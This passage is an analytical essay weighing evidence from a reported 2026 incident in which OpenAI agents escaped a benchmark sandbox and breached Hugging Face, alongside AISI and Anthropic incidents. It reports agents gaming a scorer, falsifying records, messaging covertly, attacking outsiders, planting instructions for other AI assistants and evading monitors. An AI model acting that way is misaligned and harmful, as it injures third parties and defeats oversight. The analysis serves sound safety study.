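McKerchar called the attack loud and noted that existing detections had caught it. He doubts that models will find stealth easy, since there is no public library of stealthy techniques to learn from and nothing in their training on coding tasks rewards staying hidden. The incident fits this view but doesn't confirm it, because an intrusion is weak evidence about skills the intruder had no reason to use. The agents were trying to hide from the benchmark's scorer, so their noisiness on Hugging Face's network may reflect their aims rather than the limit of their abilities.

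### The victim's records and the developer's admission

A developer that publishes a benchmark score has usually run the test, chosen the settings and kept the logs, and it has a product to sell. An intrusion leaves records with someone other than the developer. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from logs that OpenAI did not control. It published its first account before it knew whose models were responsible, so it could not have been trying to flatter OpenAI. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which a company is unlikely to do with an invented story.

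The victim had some interest in how the attack looked. A company that has lost credentials would rather have lost them to a new and formidable kind of attacker than to an ordinary one. Hugging Face also hosts open-weight models, and one lesson it drew from the incident was that defenders should keep a capable model of their own at hand. When OpenAI named its models on 21 July, its announcement included a statement from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, that the incident proved his company's long-held view about openness. These interests don't cast doubt on the logs, but they are a reason to treat a word like "sophisticated" in a victim's account with more care than a list of the machines it had to rebuild.

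OpenAI's admission is more credible because it harmed the company. Courts have long given extra weight to such statements, on the theory that people seldom invent things that hurt them. The admission invited questions about criminal liability and about OpenAI's own safety policy, and the August report was more damaging still. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concluded from that report that the company's monitoring had been inadequate.

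But a statement can include both damaging and flattering claims about its author, and only the damaging ones earn the extra trust. "Our models broke into another company and we did not notice" is damaging, but the same announcement also says something close to "Our models have state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which might appeal to a customer for security products. The August report also makes the reassuring claim that the models' propensity to attack infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. That may be true, but it is a favourable result from the developer's own test, and readers should trust it as much as other results of that kind. Forlini also noticed that the report omits the exact prompt the agents received, which an outsider would need to judge how far OpenAI had pushed them towards attacking.

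### Was the disclosure marketing?

Many people first thought the affair was an advertisement. Willison counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion of the news. He replied that anyone who believed it was marketing now had to include Hugging Face in the conspiracy. Alderson added that Hugging Face had published five days before OpenAI, without naming it. He argued that if the two companies had been working together to make open-weight models look dangerous, Hugging Face would have had no reason to announce that an open-weight model had been essential to its investigation.

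This reply succeeds against the claim that the companies invented the incident. A third company, JFrog, also had to repair its product. AISI, a public body with no model to sell, then reported unsanctioned attacks by models in its own tests. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 distinct instances.

The better critics, however, questioned how the incident was presented. Marcus Hutchins, a well-known security researcher, did not deny the break-in. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he called the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" and said the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in running such models in a weak sandbox without watching them closely. Heather Ceylan, the head of information security at the software company Box, thought the story too clean because both companies came out of it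 looking good. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a note for security staff, advised readers to treat the account as marketing until somebody independent had corroborated it.

Willison's reply does not answer these critics, since a company can still describe a real event in a flattering way. Newton addressed this criticism in Platformer, after disclosing that his fiancé works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. He doubted that any benefit to OpenAI could outweigh the harm of being seen to have lost control of a model. That is a good reason to think OpenAI would not have staged the incident, but it is less relevant to how the company would describe an incident that had already happened. The wording of the July announcement did favor OpenAI. It described an "unprecedented" event, mentioned a still more capable "pre-release model" that OpenAI never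 meant to release, and ended by encouraging defenders to apply for access to OpenAI's cyber models.

SANS was right at the time to ask for corroboration. Hugging Face's technical account and METR's investigation have since corroborated the central facts, at least that the break-in happened and which models carried it out. The critics are still right that descriptions such as "hardened" rest on the companies' own judgement.

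The July incident is unusually strong evidence in this respect, but many others are not. Fortune noted that Anthropic had disclosed in April that an early internal version of Mythos broke out of a disconnected sandbox when told to try. There, the developer set the task, kept the records and announced the result, which also advertised the model. A security vendor is in a similar position when it reports an AI attack on an unnamed customer and sells protection against such attacks. Outsiders can't check either account against a victim's record, and neither company loses much by making the disclosure. The events may be real, but the reports deserve about as much trust as a benchmark score from the same source, and perhaps less, because other people can rerun a benchmark.

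### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, shows how much these doubts matter. The new odds on a hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent probability that current models can carry out a whole intrusion on a live network, which is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. A model then gets a good benchmark score. Suppose also that such a score has a 90 per cent chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false, since a model could be good at separate tasks but unable to combine them. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise to about 1.29 and the probability to 56 per cent.

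Suppose instead that the reader learns of a corroborated intrusion. The chance that such a report would appear by now is 60 per cent if the hypothesis is true and 2 per cent if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 30, which raises the odds to 12.9 to 1 and the probability to 93 per cent.

If the intrusion happened as described, the hypothesis is true, but the probability stops at 93 per cent because the reader has only a report of it. The remaining doubt comes from the 2 per cent chance that such a report would be published even if models could not do it, for example because a human had secretly steered the attack or the investigators had blamed the wrong party. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on how reliable the report is. If the chance of a false report is 10 per cent, the ratio falls to 6 and the probability reaches only 72 per cent. At 20 per cent the ratio is 3, and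 the intrusion is no stronger as evidence than the benchmark score. If an interested company would publish such a story half the time even if models could not do it, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises only from 30 per cent to 34.

What the reader believed beforehand matters too:

| Probability before | After a good score (ratio 3) | After a doubtful report (ratio 6) | After a corroborated intrusion (ratio 30) |
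|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 24% | 61% |
| 30% | 56% | 72% | 93% |
| 60% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 90% | 96% | 98% | over 99% |

A corroborated intrusion raises the estimate of a reader who started at 30 per cent by 63 percentage points, and that of a reader who started at 90 per cent by fewer than ten. A reader whom the benchmark had already moved from 30 to 56 per cent would rise to about 97 per cent after the intrusion, a gain of 41 points instead of 63. This assumes that the score and the report could not both be wrong for the same reason. Anyone who had taken ExploitGym and AISI's ranges seriously in the spring therefore had less to learn from what happened in July than somebody who had dismissed them.

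Scott Alexander applies this reasoning to an extreme case in *Against learning from dramatic events* (Astral Codex Ten). He expects terrorists to set off a nuclear weapon once every century or two, and hopes he would not change any of his beliefs if they did so tomorrow, because he has already allowed for it. Likewise, a reader who was already nearly certain of the bare hypothesis in the example should not change that belief.

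People who already expect AI agents to be able to hack can still be wrong about much of how they behave during an intrusion. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, can hardly have doubted in August that AI agents could hack. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) nevertheless lists five things she had badly misjudged before she saw the transcripts: the number of agents, the amount of secret messaging, their goals, their willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and their efforts to falsify their own records. Most of these concern propensity, and no benchmark measured them. The Bayesian calculation cannot account for this kind of learning, because it requires the reader to write down the hypothesis first.

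### When one case is enough

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies organisations use to learn from disasters they rarely suffer. One is to examine each event in more detail and from more points of view. The other is to simulate experience the organisation has not had. METR's reading of 1,300 transcripts is an example of the first, and a cyber range is a fairly pure example of the second. On this view, incidents and tests are both ways to make up for having few past events to learn from, so setting one against the other seems a little artificial. Neither strategy guarantees valid knowledge, according to the paper.

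Events become important for reasons that have little to do with their weight as evidence. March and colleagues list an event's place in the course of history, its place in the development of beliefs, and its power as a metaphor. The July intrusion was powerful as a metaphor. McKerchar and SANS both compared the agents to a student who steals the teacher's answer key, and that image is probably what most people remember. It is misleading, because stealing answers was not the agents' main aim.

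Flyvbjerg is more optimistic, and his advice on choosing cases is the most useful guide to when a single case will generalise. He describes a clinic that wanted to know whether industrial solvents cause brain damage. It picked one workplace that followed every safety rule. If workers there had suffered damage, workers at careless firms very likely had too. Flyvbjerg calls this a "least likely" critical case. An effect found where it had the smallest chance of appearing can be expected almost everywhere else.

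An intrusion of this kind would involve a modest model, an ordinary budget and a very well-defended network. In July the conditions were nearly the opposite. OpenAI had given a great deal of computation to capable models that lacked their usual safeguards, and they attacked a company whose business involves running code and data from strangers. Success was about as likely there as anywhere, so it is little evidence about weaker models or stronger networks. A failure would have been more informative, because it would have been strong evidence that current models cannot do this at all.

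The July intrusion does generalise in one direction, to deliberate attackers. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a person with the same models and resources who wanted to break in should find it no harder than the agents did by accident. Alderson drew this conclusion within days. The intrusion is therefore a least likely case for the claim that a deliberate attacker with those models and resources could succeed against a company like Hugging Face.

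Sorting cases in this way takes knowledge that people rarely have at the start, as Flyvbjerg found in his own work. He chose the Danish city of Aalborg for a study of power and urban planning because rational planning seemed stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark. If power overrode planning in Aalborg, he reasoned, it would do so everywhere. Halfway through, he discovered that the local chamber of industry and commerce was also far stronger than its counterparts elsewhere. This made Aalborg an extreme case, so he could not generalise from it as he had planned. Readers of the July announcements similarly thought that one or two models had broken into a company, when hundreds of agents were involved, some with far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI sells to its customers.

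## How much of the result was the model's own capability?

The break-in needed a capable model, but also tools, a great deal of computation, a way for agents to communicate, filters that OpenAI had switched off, and weaknesses at two companies. If several of these were necessary, removing any one of those would have prevented the result, so the model's contribution can't be stated as a percentage. Dubach notes that people chose the goal, the tools, the computation and the permissions, and that the model was one component of that system.

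A more useful question for defenders is which of these advantages an outside attacker would also have. Advantages that an attacker can buy or copy make the incident a warning about attacks in general, while those that existed only inside OpenAI's research environment make it more specific to OpenAI.

### The model

Only a small number of OpenAI employees used the main model, the unreleased research prototype. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, so its greater capability probably came from its training. Some of what it learned was accidental. According to OpenAI, agents could reach the internet and leave each other messages through the package server during its training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning its models wrote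 during training and found that they had increasingly cheated in this way, probed the surrounding infrastructure and shared data with other agents as training went on.

These findings are about propensity, but a model that practises probing systems and is rewarded when it succeeds may well get better at it too.

An outside attacker cannot use this model, because OpenAI encrypted it and withdrew it from research after the incident. This may not help for long. In August, OpenAI expected that many other models, including open ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities". GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy support that forecast, at least for OpenAI's own models.

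Sol provides a rough comparison, since it took the same test without filters and could use the same message board. OpenAI searched its records for agents that had used the board and gave METR the 1,196 transcripts it found. Sol produced 122 of these, or about 10 per cent, but made up only about 5 per cent of the attackers. Sol agents that found the board may have been less willing or less able to join the attack, or the two figures may measure slightly different things. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a rate for either model without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

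### The harness and the 100-fold result

The harness gave the agents a command line, a programming language, and in some cases a browser and a way to install packages. An attacker can get similar tools for little or no money. The instructions also did not encourage an attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, each agent was told to use only its assigned flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another route.

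After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's request) than with the short, generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. Elsewhere in the same technical report, OpenAI attributes a drop of the same size to the harness and prompt of Codex, its programming product, and calls the experiments preliminary.

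As a hypothetical example, if 5 in 100 runs had attacked outside systems under the test prompt, a 100-fold drop would leave 5 in 10,000. OpenAI has not published the actual starting rate or the number of runs. It says the propensity "can drop" this far, which could describe either a typical result or the best one.

OpenAI gave the same model different instructions and software, and it attacked less often, so the result is about the model's propensity to attack. The model could still find flaws, and would presumably use that skill if asked. A criminal would write a system prompt that demanded an attack, so the experiment is reassuring about accidents but doesn't show how dangerous the model would be if used maliciously.

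A production harness may also restrict the agent's tools, so some of the fall could reflect what the agent was unable to do. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the published result doesn't show how much each contributed. Any such limit would still be part of the harness, so an attacker who can run the model in different software would avoid it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which the company updated in September, says that OpenAI first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem but now sees it as the work of models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The new diagnosis puts more weight on the models' propensity to misbehave. It may well be the right explanation of why the agents attacked, but it has no bearing on how much they were able to do once they had started.

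### Computation

In July, OpenAI reported that its models had used "a substantial amount of inference compute" getting out of the sandbox. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while it works, rather than during training. The August report adds that agents received a range of reasoning budgets, some far beyond those in OpenAI's public products, and that the agents most involved had used very large amounts of reasoning. Many ran for days. OpenAI withheld the exact budgets, but METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits to have models read the records, which gives some idea of the scale.

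Agents with larger budgets were more likely to find and join the message board. More reasoning may make a model a better hacker, but an agent that runs for three days also has more time to come across the board than one that runs for three hours. The longer it is stuck on a task, the more chances it has to try something forbidden. OpenAI's figures do not separate the effect of greater skill from that of greater opportunity.

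A well-funded attacker could afford this much computation, though most criminals probably could not. But a deliberate attack should need much less. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 found the board, and most of what they did there before 11 July was work on schemes to deceive the benchmark's scorer. Someone who only wanted to get into Hugging Face would not have to pay for any of that. The total therefore overstates the cost of the attack, but nobody has published by how much.

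### Hundreds of copies

Most of the milestones that METR lists as probably out of reach for a single agent concern the scorer rather than Hugging Face. The agents built altered versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, extracted information about how the scorer ran, and developed ways to falsify their own records. A single agent could not have done some of this even in principle, because an agent stops running when it submits its answer. To find out what happens after submission, one agent has to end its run by submitting, and another has to receive the information.

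The break-in itself depended less clearly on the number of agents. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the compromise to one instance of the prototype, whereas METR credits the two main steps of 11 July to two agents, so in both accounts very few agents made the decisive discoveries. The group still contributed. The agent that found the Hugging Face credentials was following up a request on the board, and agents shared the outside base from which they launched the attack. After one agent showed that it could read private files, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent.

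Sharing can matter far more than numbers alone, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a break-in takes three discoveries, and an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making each one:

- One agent working alone succeeds one time in a million.
- If 700 agents work separately, the chance that any of them makes all three discoveries is still only about 0.07 per cent.
- If they share every discovery, so that all 700 can work on the next step, the chance is about 99.7 per cent.

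The calculation assumes that the agents' attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so the real gain would be smaller, but the difference between separate and shared work would still be large.

"A model's capability" therefore has no single meaning when hundreds of copies act together. ExploitGym measured what one agent achieved in one two-hour attempt. A tester could instead give a model 700 separate attempts and count the best, or let 700 agents share their findings, and the same model would get three different scores. The July intrusion is evidence about agents that share their findings, so it shouldn't be used to judge what one agent can do in an afternoon.

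The ability to cooperate is also part of the model's capability. Seven hundred copies of a much weaker model might have filled the board with useless messages. OpenAI had trained the prototype to work with other agents, and the agents on the board divided up the work, appointed owners for shared tasks and invented a way to sign messages after one accidentally impersonated another. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

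METR cautions that it is hard to tell how much this coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer during the period METR studied, and since OpenAI's version had no judge to deceive, their efforts could not have improved their scores. There was also a good deal of confusion. One agent announced a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Others overwrote shared files or confidently predicted events that did not happen. METR also worried that the models it used to read the transcripts had exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

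An outside attacker could easily arrange cooperation between agents. The July agents had to find one another and fit their messages into folder names, while an attacker could give every copy access to an ordinary shared folder. OpenAI already sells systems in which agents delegate work to one another. Running hundreds of copies without the provider noticing would be harder, but someone running an open-weight model on private hardware would not have that problem.

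### The missing safeguards

OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers for the test. Its agreement with METR did not cover whether the classifiers would have stopped the attack, but METR thought they would probably have blocked many of the actions. OpenAI found that they would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe. This fits Wang and colleagues' result that GPT-5.5 solved nothing with the default filters on.

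These evaluations also ran without OpenAI's existing monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI says that the version deployed in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That version may have done better than one built before the incident, because OpenAI had been improving its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour with the incident in mind.

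The models' training against harmful behaviour was still at least partly in place, but it had little effect. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and left. Another reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after a fellow agent messaged it to do so within six minutes. An attacker who controls the instructions could presumably apply the same pressure.

Customers who use a public model through its provider normally face both filters and monitoring, but there are exceptions. Cardiet (2026), in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, points out that after the attack OpenAI let Hugging Face join a programme that gives vetted security teams models with weaker filters, which is much the same condition that preceded the attack. The owner of an open-weight model can run it with no outside filter.

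### Weaknesses at the two companies

Some security engineers think the weaknesses explain nearly all of the result. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls the incident an operational failure, not an AI capability result. OpenAI kept its agents in separate sandboxes but let them all reach one shared server with network access, which Horatau considers a classic failure of isolation. Web browsers have long had further barriers behind the sandbox because their designers assume an attacker will eventually break out of it, but OpenAI's test environment did not follow that principle.

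The company's handling of the warnings supports this criticism. When the company investigated the package server on 5 July, the managers in charge did not understand the significance of the message board, even though another team had seen agents using it in May. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. Some weaknesses remained after the break-in. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage and used them to regain administrator access, which took much less ingenuity than the original compromise.

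But all of this explains how the agents reached the internet, and an outside attacker already has internet access. OpenAI deserves criticism for the poor sandbox, but that should hardly make defenders at Hugging Face or elsewhere feel safer. The weaknesses that mattered to them were at Hugging Face: its users had left working credentials in public, it had to process files from strangers, and the servers that processed those files held credentials for more important systems. Any capable attacker could have used these weaknesses before Hugging Face fixed them.

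Horatau's contrast between operational failure and capability is therefore too sharp. A badly designed sandbox will not contain a model that can find unknown flaws but might contain a less capable one, so how much harm the bad design causes depends on the model.

### Familiar steps or new flaws?

Security writers also disagree about whether the attack was new. McKerchar says its tactics "were not novel", because the agents exploited a flaw, stole credentials and used them to move further in, as human intruders do. Cardiet describes "a chain of familiar primitives run without fatigue", where a primitive is a basic building block of an attack. Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier reprints, similarly describes a "standard escalation shape" after the first foothold. Elastic, which sells security software, matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules that its customers can already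 switch on. It did this after the attack, using Hugging Face's timeline, so the match does not show that a customer would have stopped the attack.

However, OpenAI stressed in July that its models had found "novel attack paths in real-world systems without source-code access", although some of the software was open source. Willison (2026) called the attack "very sophisticated" after reading Hugging Face's technical account.

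Much of this disagreement comes from applying "novel" to different parts of the attack. The flaws were new, but the steps followed a familiar order. OpenAI made both points in August, when it wrote that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" but make attackers considerably more capable.

The event can also be both unsurprising and important. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that it followed from two things people already knew, that models cheat on benchmarks and that they had become excellent hackers. On capability, the article largely agrees with the writers who saw nothing new. It still objects to accounts that play down the fact that a misaligned AI had gone rogue, but that objection concerns the model's propensity.

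Defenders' priorities depend somewhat on which reading is right. If the steps are familiar, existing measures still work and the main problem is speed. A company should then watch for stolen credentials and suspicious movement between machines, and have someone who can respond at the weekend. If models can cheaply find flaws that no vendor knows about (zero-days), prompt patching is not enough, because no patch exists when the attack begins. A company then has to assume that an intruder will get through some of its software, and limit what a compromised machine can reach. Small organisations would have particular reason to worry, because attackers would seldom have used a scarce, expensive zero-day on them before.

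Defenders can act without deciding which reading is right. McKerchar accepts that the models found zero-days and still recommends measures that block common methods of exploitation, because these can work whether or not the flaw is known. The view that the steps were familiar is dangerous only if a company concludes from it that it needs to do nothing. Hugging Face's software detected the familiar steps, but the agents still got into its clusters.

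### What carries over to other models

The July agents had no production filters and mostly ran on a model that outsiders cannot obtain, so few conclusions about them apply unchanged to other models or deployments. Sol is the only publicly available model known to have taken part, and no open-weight model took part in the attack. The entries for other models are therefore inferences, and those for open-weight models are the least certain.

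| Conclusion from July | Public model, safeguards on | Public model, safeguards removed | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can find unknown flaws and complete a break-in | Not shown; filters should block most attempts | Shown for the prototype, not for Sol; likely for stronger successors | Not shown; OpenAI expected comparable models "soon" |
| An agent can repeat an attack that another agent worked out | Not shown; filters should block most attempts | Yes: Sol did this | Likely for strong models, since it takes less skill |
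| Agents that share discoveries can achieve more than one agent | Probably, but the provider can watch for it | Yes, if the model cooperates well | Probably, within the limits of the attacker's hardware |
| Agents may attack outsiders without being asked | Much less often, according to OpenAI's experiment | Yes: some Sol agents joined in | Unknown; depends on training and harness |
| Existing monitoring can detect the attack | Probably | Yes in July; less certain if the attacker asks for stealth | Probably, with the same doubt about stealth |

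## What does one event say about how often it would happen?

The July intrusion shows that agents of that kind can do at least what these agents did, and perhaps more. But a single event gives almost no information about how often defenders should expect something like it, because estimating a frequency requires knowing the number of runs or opportunities in which the event could have happened.

For July, the public knows only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Even an exact number would leave the rate of break-ins very uncertain. If a laboratory runs 1,000 independent tests and sees one break-in, the estimated rate is one in 1,000, but the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. The highest plausible rate is therefore more than 200 times the lowest. The estimate will also tend to be too high if people started counting only because the break-in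 had happened.

The number of events is also uncertain. An attack leaves no public trace if it fails early, if the victim doesn't notice it, or if the company responsible doesn't disclose it. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own old test records and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing. The earliest intrusion was in April, so for about three months a count of known cases would have put Anthropic's total at zero.

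### Seven hundred agents, about one event

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but treating them as 700 observations may not show how often agents would do this. They would be 3.5 per cent of the agents if OpenAI launched 20,000, and 0.8 per cent if it launched 90,000.

Neither figure is very informative, because the agents were reading the same message board and did not each decide alone whether to attack. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. Participation also jumped after one agent showed that it could read Hugging Face's private files. If that agent had failed, the same models with the same instructions might have produced far fewer attackers, or no break-in at all.

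Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. If *m* observations have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about the underlying rate as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent observations. For 700 agents, the effective sample size is about 88 at a correlation of 0.01, 10 at 0.1, and 2 at 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation between the July agents, but it must have been high because they shared a plan, a base and a set of stolen credentials. As evidence about frequency, the attack is therefore much closer to one event than to 700.

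A second observation would require running the whole evaluation again with new agents. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, did this for the first step of the incident, when agents began using a channel nobody had assigned to them. They ran 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in separate containers on an offline network. Half could not finish their task because the key they needed had gone to another agent. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests on it. When the file instead listed a read-only copy of a software server, none of 70 agents posted.

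This suggests that the first step was not due to a peculiarity of OpenAI's prototype. But this result also has a problem with dependence, because the paper's significance test treats every agent as a separate observation even though all 35 stuck agents read the others' posts. The experiment could not reproduce the break-in itself.

### The AISI incident

The incident at AISI between 25 and 28 July 2026 happened in a known number of runs. AISI had run seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old cyber range with a new one. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and they stopped every run within an hour.

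AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Most were part of the campaign to get the malicious code accepted. Besides inventing identities, the agent sent real people harmful files and left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

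Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. The interval comes from asking which true rates would make ten a reasonably unsurprising result. At a true rate of 4.5 per cent, 122 independent runs would produce 5.5 bad ones on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3, and ten is about as far above that average as chance usually reaches. At 14.4 per cent the average would be 17.6, with a standard deviation of 3.9, and ten is about as far below it. The same method (the Wilson interval) gives these figures for each model:

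| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The overall figure depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, so it is not the rate of any one model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, about 26 would have been bad at the rate seen in its 43 runs. With Sol, the number would have been three or four. CPO Magazine's *AI Agents Turn to Hacking and Deception in AISI Security Tests* reported unsanctioned action in "about 1 out of 12 runs". The arithmetic is correct, but the figure applies only to this mixture of models. Counting actions instead of runs can also mislead. *Deviant Machines* (2026) lists 17 actions by Mythos 5 across 43 runs, which a reader could mistake for bad behaviour in 40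 per cent of runs, but the actions occurred in only nine.

Even the figure for Mythos 5 is less certain than its interval suggests. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The runs were not independent, so the intervals in the table are probably too narrow.

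These rates also can't be applied to ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters, given the agents internet access and set them a difficult hacking task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible, but some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way, so the faulty prompts only partly explain the behaviour. Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets in these conditions. Most customers don't ask for anything like this, and OpenAI's experiment with its production software suggests that a model can be far less likely to attack in that setting.

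### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

Anthropic reviewed a much larger set, 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found the three intrusions in six of them. Its prompts had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left a connection open.

Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching a fictional company, found a real one with the same name and attacked it, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model stole that company's credentials and used them to get further in. In the last case, an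 unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. AISI's 8.2 per cent is some 1,900 times higher, but AISI counted unsuccessful attempts, while Anthropic counted only cases in which a model got into a real system. Anthropic's 141,006 runs also presumably include a great many in which the model could reach its intended target and had no reason to look further. A better denominator would be the number of runs with an open connection and an unreachable target, which Anthropic's statement does not give. If there were 600 such runs, the rate would be 1 per cent.

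These incidents add rather little evidence of what the models can do. The models got in by basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and the same models do harder things in tests. A real intrusion against a poorly defended victim can demonstrate less capability than a benchmark does.

Anthropic was more interested in how the models behaved when they saw signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it but went back to believing it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that these are isolated incidents and that it would need more testing to be confident. That warning deserves more weight than the pattern, because the newest model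 had only one run in which to stop. A model that stops only half the time would have a 50% chance of producing the same result.

### What a clean record can prove

Most tests end without an incident, but even a long run of such tests does not prove safety. By the rule of three, if *n* independent runs produce no incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

If an event has probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Once that chance falls below 5 per cent, the rate is hard to reconcile with having seen no events. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is where *np* equals 3. After 100 runs without the event, a rate of 3 per cent is still plausible, and ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 such runs.

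The five other models in AISI's test had 44 clean runs between them, so their combined rate of bad runs could be nearly 7 per cent. The table gives 8 per cent because the Wilson method allows for error at both ends. The models averaged fewer than nine runs each, and a model with nine clean runs could still have a rate of up to a third. We therefore can't conclude from this test that any of them is safer than Sol, which had one bad run in 35.

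Larger tests give better estimates of how often a behaviour occurs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up to its incident, tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, several times each. Every challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs, nor did GPT-5.5 in 500. By the rule of three, the true rate on these challenges could still be as high as 1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.5.

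Those limits assume independent runs, but the 300 runs of Opus 5.5 were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If the three attempts at a scenario nearly always turn out alike, there are effectively about 100 observations and the limit rises to 3 per cent.

A more serious problem is that models may behave well because they recognise a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer Anthropic models, which had few or no attacks, suspected this far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. More runs would only measure more precisely how the models act when they suspect a test. GPT-5.5's zero is doubtful for another reason. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might attack more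 often where the obstacles are smaller.

Work by Wang, Alam and colleagues shows how much a finding of no harm can depend on the test's set-up. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds reported incidents offline and runs current models on them. Of its 108 reconstructions, which cover 96 incidents, 51 at first produced no harm with any of five models in 15 to 30 runs each. That is too few runs to rule out harm rates of roughly 10 to 20 per cent. When the researchers looked for the reason, older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of the 51 without any change to the reconstruction, so current models may well have stopped making those mistakes. Another 16 produced harm after the researchers corrected the reconstruction, in three cases just by giving the agent more turns.

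The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed the event. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught its three incidents. Anthropic began looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and before then it had no incidents on record only because nobody had checked.

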